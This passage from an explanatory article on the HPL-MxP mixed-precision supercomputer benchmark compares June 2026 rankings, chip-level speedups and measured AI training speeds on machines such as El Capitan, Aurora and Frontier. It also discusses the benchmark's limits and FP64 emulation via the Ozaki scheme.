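| Theoretical FP16 speed of each, in trillion operations per second | 130 | 981 | 7.5 times |
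| Share of that speed reached in the benchmark | 13% | 38% | 2.9 times |

Faster low-precision hardware was therefore the largest source of growth. Part of that gain comes from processor size, because an MI300A contains several pieces of silicon and uses much more power than a V100. But larger machines can't explain most of the rise, because Fugaku and El Capitan draw almost the same power when running HPL (29.9 and 29.7 megawatts), and El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is more than eight times as high.

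The share of theoretical speed depends on the hardware as well as the program, so the last row is only a rough measure of better code. Summit is clearer evidence that better code raised scores, because its score tripled on the same hardware. Software was also probably the main reason Frontier's score rose 45 percent in its first year.

Faster matrix units are harder to use fully. Frontier's 11.4 exaflop/s was about 79 percent of its theoretical FP16 speed, twice El Capitan's share. El Capitan's MI300A has about 2.6 times the theoretical FP16 speed of Frontier's MI250X, but each one contributed only about a quarter more to the score, roughly 375 trillion operations per second against 303 trillion. Memory, the network and limits on electrical power may all reduce its speed. A better program might raise El Capitan's score considerably, as happened on Summit, but the score alone isn't enough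 to determine how much of the gap software could close.

### Why old scores stay in the table

A score stays in the HPL-MxP table until the machine's owner submits a better one or the machine leaves the list. Fugaku's 2.0 exaflop/s, set in November 2020, was still listed in June 2026.

A new attempt takes almost the whole machine away from its users for the final run of several hours and for the tests beforehand. Aurora made no further full-system submissions after November 2024, when it entered regular service and Argonne gave the time to scientific projects. Goto and colleagues wrote that the same program settings were still standard for Aurora in September 2026.

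Machines in the same table may have had very different amounts of tuning. Frontier's score reflects more than two years of improvements since its first full-system run, while El Capitan's score is its first published result.

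## Does HPL-MxP show how fast a machine is for AI?

HPL-MxP gives a rough idea of how fast a machine can train a neural network, and a much better one than HPL does. In the published training runs compared below, processors ran at 28 to 83 percent of their HPL-MxP speed. That range is wide enough that, of two machines with similar scores, the one with the lower score could train faster.

### The two rankings in June 2026

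This table combines the HPL and HPL-MxP results that TOP500 published in June 2026. Scores are in exaflop/s, and El Capitan's speedup uses its newer HPL score.

| Machine | HPL rank | HPL score | HPL-MxP rank | HPL-MxP score | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 2 | 1.809 | 1 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 4 | 1.012 | 2 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 3 | 1.353 | 3 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 1 | 2.198 | 4 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
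| JUPITER Booster | 5 | 1.000 | 5 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| HPC7 | 6 | 0.572 | 6 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| CHIE-4 | 21 | 0.135 | 7 | 3.3 | 24.4 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 19 | 0.145 | 8 | 2.37 or 1.22 | 16.4 or 8.3 |
| LUMI | 11 | 0.380 | 9 | 2.35 | 6.2 |
| Fugaku | 9 | 0.442 | 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The same six machines lead both rankings because larger machines score higher on both benchmarks, but some machines do much better on one than on the other. SoftBank's CHIE-4 is 21st on HPL and seventh on HPL-MxP. LineShine scores 21 percent higher than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as high on HPL-MxP. JUPITER Booster scores less than half as high as LineShine on HPL, but their HPL-MxP scores differ by less than 0.01 percent.

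### Where the speedups come from

A machine's speedup depends mainly on how much faster its chips are in low precision than in FP64. 翁 reported that LineShine runs entirely on CPUs. Its speedup of 3.6 would fit a ratio of about four, which is also the ratio for Fugaku, the other CPU-only machine in the table. But TOP500 lists no theoretical FP16 speed for LineShine's processors, so the ratio could be higher and the program less well tuned.

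JUPITER's NVIDIA GH200 chips have a theoretical speed of 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 67 trillion in FP64, a ratio of about 15. CHIE-4 uses NVIDIA's newer B200, which reaches about 2,250 trillion in FP16 but only about 40 trillion in FP64, a ratio of about 56. Each machine's speedup is roughly half its chip's ratio.

TOP500 called CHIE-4's speedup of 24.4 impressive, but part of it comes from slow FP64. The machine's core count implies 4,088 chips, which gives these measured speeds per chip:

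| Trillion operations per second per chip | HPL | HPL-MxP | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH200 (JUPITER Booster) | 42 | 337 | 7.9 |
| B200 (CHIE-4) | 33 | 807 | 24.4 |

The B200 was 2.4 times as fast as the GH200 on HPL-MxP and about 22 percent slower on HPL. If it had matched the GH200 on HPL, CHIE-4's speedup would have been about 19. A chip maker could raise the speedup further by removing FP64 circuits, which would not make the chip any faster for AI. The HPL-MxP score itself is therefore a better guide to AI speed than the speedup. (The factor of 2.4 is close to the ratio of the chips' theoretical FP16 speeds, so CHIE-4 probably ran the benchmark in 16 bits.)

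### How fast the machines train real models

The closest match between the benchmark and real training comes from Aurora. Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (*AERIS*, 2025) trained a neural network to forecast the weather from four decades of past data. They ran a version with 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes. Most of the arithmetic was in BF16, the format Aurora used for HPL-MxP. To get the speed, they calculated the number of operations from the network's size and divided it by the time for the whole training loop, including data loading and communication.

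AERIS trained on Aurora at 10.21 exaflop/s, or 1.01 petaflop/s per node. That is 83 percent of the 1.225 petaflop/s per node that Aurora reached on HPL-MxP. On HPL, Aurora reached only 0.11 petaflop/s per node, about a ninth of its per-node speed when training AERIS.

Other networks did not come as close. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) reports measured training speeds for large language models on Frontier and on Alps, a Swiss machine. The next table compares these results with those from AERIS. Alps has no HPL-MxP score, so its row uses the speed per chip of JUPITER, which has the same type of processor. LUMI's row assumes that its HPL-MxP run used all the GPUs implied by its core count.

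| Machine | Network | GPUs used | Training speed per GPU, trillion operations per second | Share of HPL-MxP speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | AERIS, 40 billion parameters | 60,480 | 169 | 83% |
| Aurora | AERIS, 80 billion | 49,920 | 106 | 52% |
| Aurora | AERIS, 1.3 billion | 11,520 | 95 | 47% |
| LUMI | AERIS, 26 billion | 4,032 | 133 | 66% |
| Alps | Language model, 60 billion | 6,144 | 232 | 69% |
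| Frontier | Language model, 320 billion | 16,384 | 84 | 28% |

The three Aurora rows show how much speed can vary on a single machine. The smallest network does less arithmetic for each number its GPUs exchange, so communication takes more of the time. The largest probably lost much of its speed to idle GPUs. The AERIS team divided each network into stages that handle different layers. Later stages wait for the first data to reach them, and earlier stages wait while the last data finish. With p stages and m batches of data per update, GPUs are idle for about (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. The 40-billion-parameter network had 20 stages and 140 batches, which gives about 12 percent. The 80-billion-parameter network had 26 stages and 52 batches, which gives 32 percent.

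Smaller training runs on Frontier reached a higher share of theoretical speed than the 22 percent in the 320-billion run. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports 38 percent for a model with 22 billion parameters and 32 percent for one with a trillion. Those results are about 49 and 40 percent of Frontier's HPL-MxP speed. On a single Frontier node, the language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reached 57 percent of theoretical speed. The models and programs differ, so communication between nodes is probably only part of the reason the large run was slower.

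Frontier and Alps also show that HPL-MxP can be misleading when comparing chips. On HPL-MxP, a GH200 in JUPITER is only about 11 percent faster than one of Frontier's MI250X GPUs. When Singh and colleagues trained language models with the same software on both chips, the GH200 was 2.7 times as fast. The ratio of the chips' theoretical 16-bit speeds, 2.6, is much closer to that result. The Frontier run used more GPUs, which lowers the speed of each, but even the 22-billion-parameter model reached only 147 trillion operations per second per MI250X, against 232 trillion for the GH200. The small difference on HPL-MxP may partly reflect the years of tuning behind Frontier's score.

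HPL-MxP is also not an upper limit on training speed. Singh and colleagues list a run in which the MegaScale system trained a language model on 12,288 NVIDIA A100 chips at 55 percent of their theoretical speed. JUPITER reached about 34 percent of its chips' theoretical speed on HPL-MxP. The A100 is older than JUPITER's chips, though, and its slower matrix units are easier to keep busy.

### What the benchmark leaves out

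HPL-MxP does a lot of arithmetic with each number it reads from memory, but some AI work does very little. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip reads every weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) once for each new word or part of a word, and does one multiplication and one addition with it. A BF16 weight is two bytes, so the chip does only one operation per byte. An MI250X can read 3.2 trillion bytes per second, according to Hatanpää and colleagues, so it can do at most about 3.2 trillion operations per second on this task, less than 1 percent of its theoretical 16-bit speed. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each weight several times per read. Even so, a machine with faster memory might generate text much faster than another with the same HPL-MxP score.

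HPL-MxP also differs from many AI workloads in how processors communicate. It sends strips of the matrix between processors in a regular pattern known in advance. Many language models now use a "mixture of experts", in which the model sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks changes from one piece to the next, so the traffic between GPUs is irregular. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained such models on Aurora. They found it faster to send every piece of text to all GPUs in a group than to send each piece only where it was needed. This moved more data, but the communication library handled the regular pattern better.

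With careful programming, these models can still run efficiently on a large machine. When Vooturi and colleagues increased the number of GPUs from 192 to 6,144, each GPU kept about 90 percent of its speed. Their faster software for the sub-networks and for updating the weights made training up to 1.71 times as fast on the same hardware, which no HPL-MxP score could have predicted.

Because of its 16-bit minimum, HPL-MxP also doesn't measure some of the speed of newer chips. Companies now train some models partly in FP8 or FP4, a 4-bit format. A B200 is theoretically twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16 and four times as fast in FP4, but neither format can raise a machine's score under the current rules.

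Finally, operations per second don't measure how well a model learns. Vooturi and colleagues trained two models on the same 4 trillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. One was a conventional model with 1.3 billion parameters. The other, a mixture of experts, had 6.9 billion parameters but used only 1.3 billion for each token, so both models needed about the same amount of arithmetic. The mixture of experts averaged 67.0 percent on a set of standard tests, compared with 60.3 percent for the conventional model. It matched the conventional model's final result after about an eighth of the training.

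MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, addresses this problem by measuring how long a system takes to train a specified model to a target quality. In its main category, all entrants train the same model on the same data. They can use FP8 or FP4, but a run counts only if the model reaches the target. The time therefore reflects the effects of memory, communication and rounding errors on training. But MLPerf reports results separately for each model and for systems of very different sizes, and its entrants rarely use a whole national supercomputer. It doesn't produce a single ranking comparable to the TOP500.

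### What HPL-MxP does well

HPL-MxP is most useful for comparing large machines from different manufacturers, because every entrant solves the same kind of problem to the same accuracy and is scored with the same formula. Training speeds are harder to compare because researchers count operations in different ways. For example, training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which adds about a third to the arithmetic, according to Hatanpää and colleagues. Counting the repeated work raises the reported speed even though the training is no faster.

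A full HPL-MxP run also tests whether thousands of nodes can work together for hours, which a theoretical speed cannot show. Goto and colleagues value HPL and HPL-MxP partly because they show how stable a system is. Large training runs need the same stability, often for weeks.

However, HPL-MxP overestimates how fast a machine is for scientific computing. Many simulations produce sparse matrices, in which nearly all entries are zero, and spend most of their time reading data. In 2022, Yamazaki and colleagues proposed HPG-MxP, a mixed-precision benchmark for such problems. When Oak Ridge researchers ran HPG-MxP on Frontier, it was only 1.6 times as fast with FP64 and FP32 combined as with FP64 alone.

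The gain is small because of how computers store sparse matrices. Each nonzero entry typically needs eight bytes for its FP64 value and four for its position. Switching to FP32 halves the size of the value but not of the position, so the entry shrinks from 12 bytes to eight, and reading the matrix can be at most 1.5 times as fast. The program's lists of unknowns contain only values, so reading them can be twice as fast. A gain of 1.6 is therefore close to the limit set by memory speed, and faster matrix units would hardly increase it.

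### The missing AI clusters

Most of the world's AI computing is not in the HPL-MxP table. Companies that build private clusters have little reason to interrupt paying work for a benchmark, and *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running HPL as a distraction for them. In November 2026, only 27 of the TOP500's machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. 翁 reported that the list's organisers see growth moving to large AI clusters.

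The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing equals more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Five American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. An H100 has a theoretical 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so 15 million of them would reach about 14,800 exaflop/s. The ten scores in the HPL-MxP table add up to about 70 exaflop/s.

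That comparison sets a theoretical speed against measured ones. If H100s ran HPL-MxP as fast as JUPITER's chips, which are closely related, 15 million of them would score about 5,100 exaflop/s. The ten listed machines together would have about 1.4 percent of that. This is a rough estimate, because the 15 million chips are spread over many clusters and include other types counted as H100 equivalents.

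At JUPITER's rate, a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to match El Capitan's score. The AI company xAI announced in 2024 that its Colossus cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s. Those chips had a theoretical 16-bit speed of about 99 exaflop/s and might have scored about 34 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, twice El Capitan's score. El Capitan is the fastest machine that has entered, but it is almost certainly not the fastest in the world at this kind of calculation.

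### Emulating FP64

Software that produces FP64 results on low-precision matrix units could bring the two rankings closer together. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each number into slices of a few digits, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. In decimal, for example, 1,234 × 5,678 becomes (1,200 + 34) × (5,600 + 78), which takes four smaller multiplications. An FP64 number needs about eight slices of seven bits. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of the other would take 64 multiplications, but 28 of the products are too small to matter, which leaves 36.

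Emulation is faster than ordinary FP64 if the low-precision units are more than 36 times as fast. A B200 can theoretically do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 125 trillion emulated FP64 operations, which is about three times its ordinary FP64 speed. If CHIE-4 achieved that full gain on HPL, its speedup would fall from 24 to about 8, and it would have ranked around 11th in June 2026. Splitting the numbers and adding up the products also take time, so the real gain would be smaller. Newer versions of the method need fewer multiplications.

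HPL suits emulation well because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but other programs may benefit much less. AMD says that the Ozaki scheme suits fewer than 10 percent of supercomputing workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). AMD had a commercial interest in this argument because it was promoting a chip with fast FP64 circuits at the time.

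The TOP500's long-standing rule is open to interpretation on whether an emulated run should count. It requires the same number of operations as HPL-MxP, but in double precision. It also excludes programs that solve the equations in lower precision and then refine the answer, as HPL-MxP does. Emulation doesn't clearly fall under that exclusion, because each matrix multiplication can be as accurate as in FP64 and the answer needs no refinement. But it is unclear whether a multiplication assembled from dozens of 8-bit ones is a double-precision operation.
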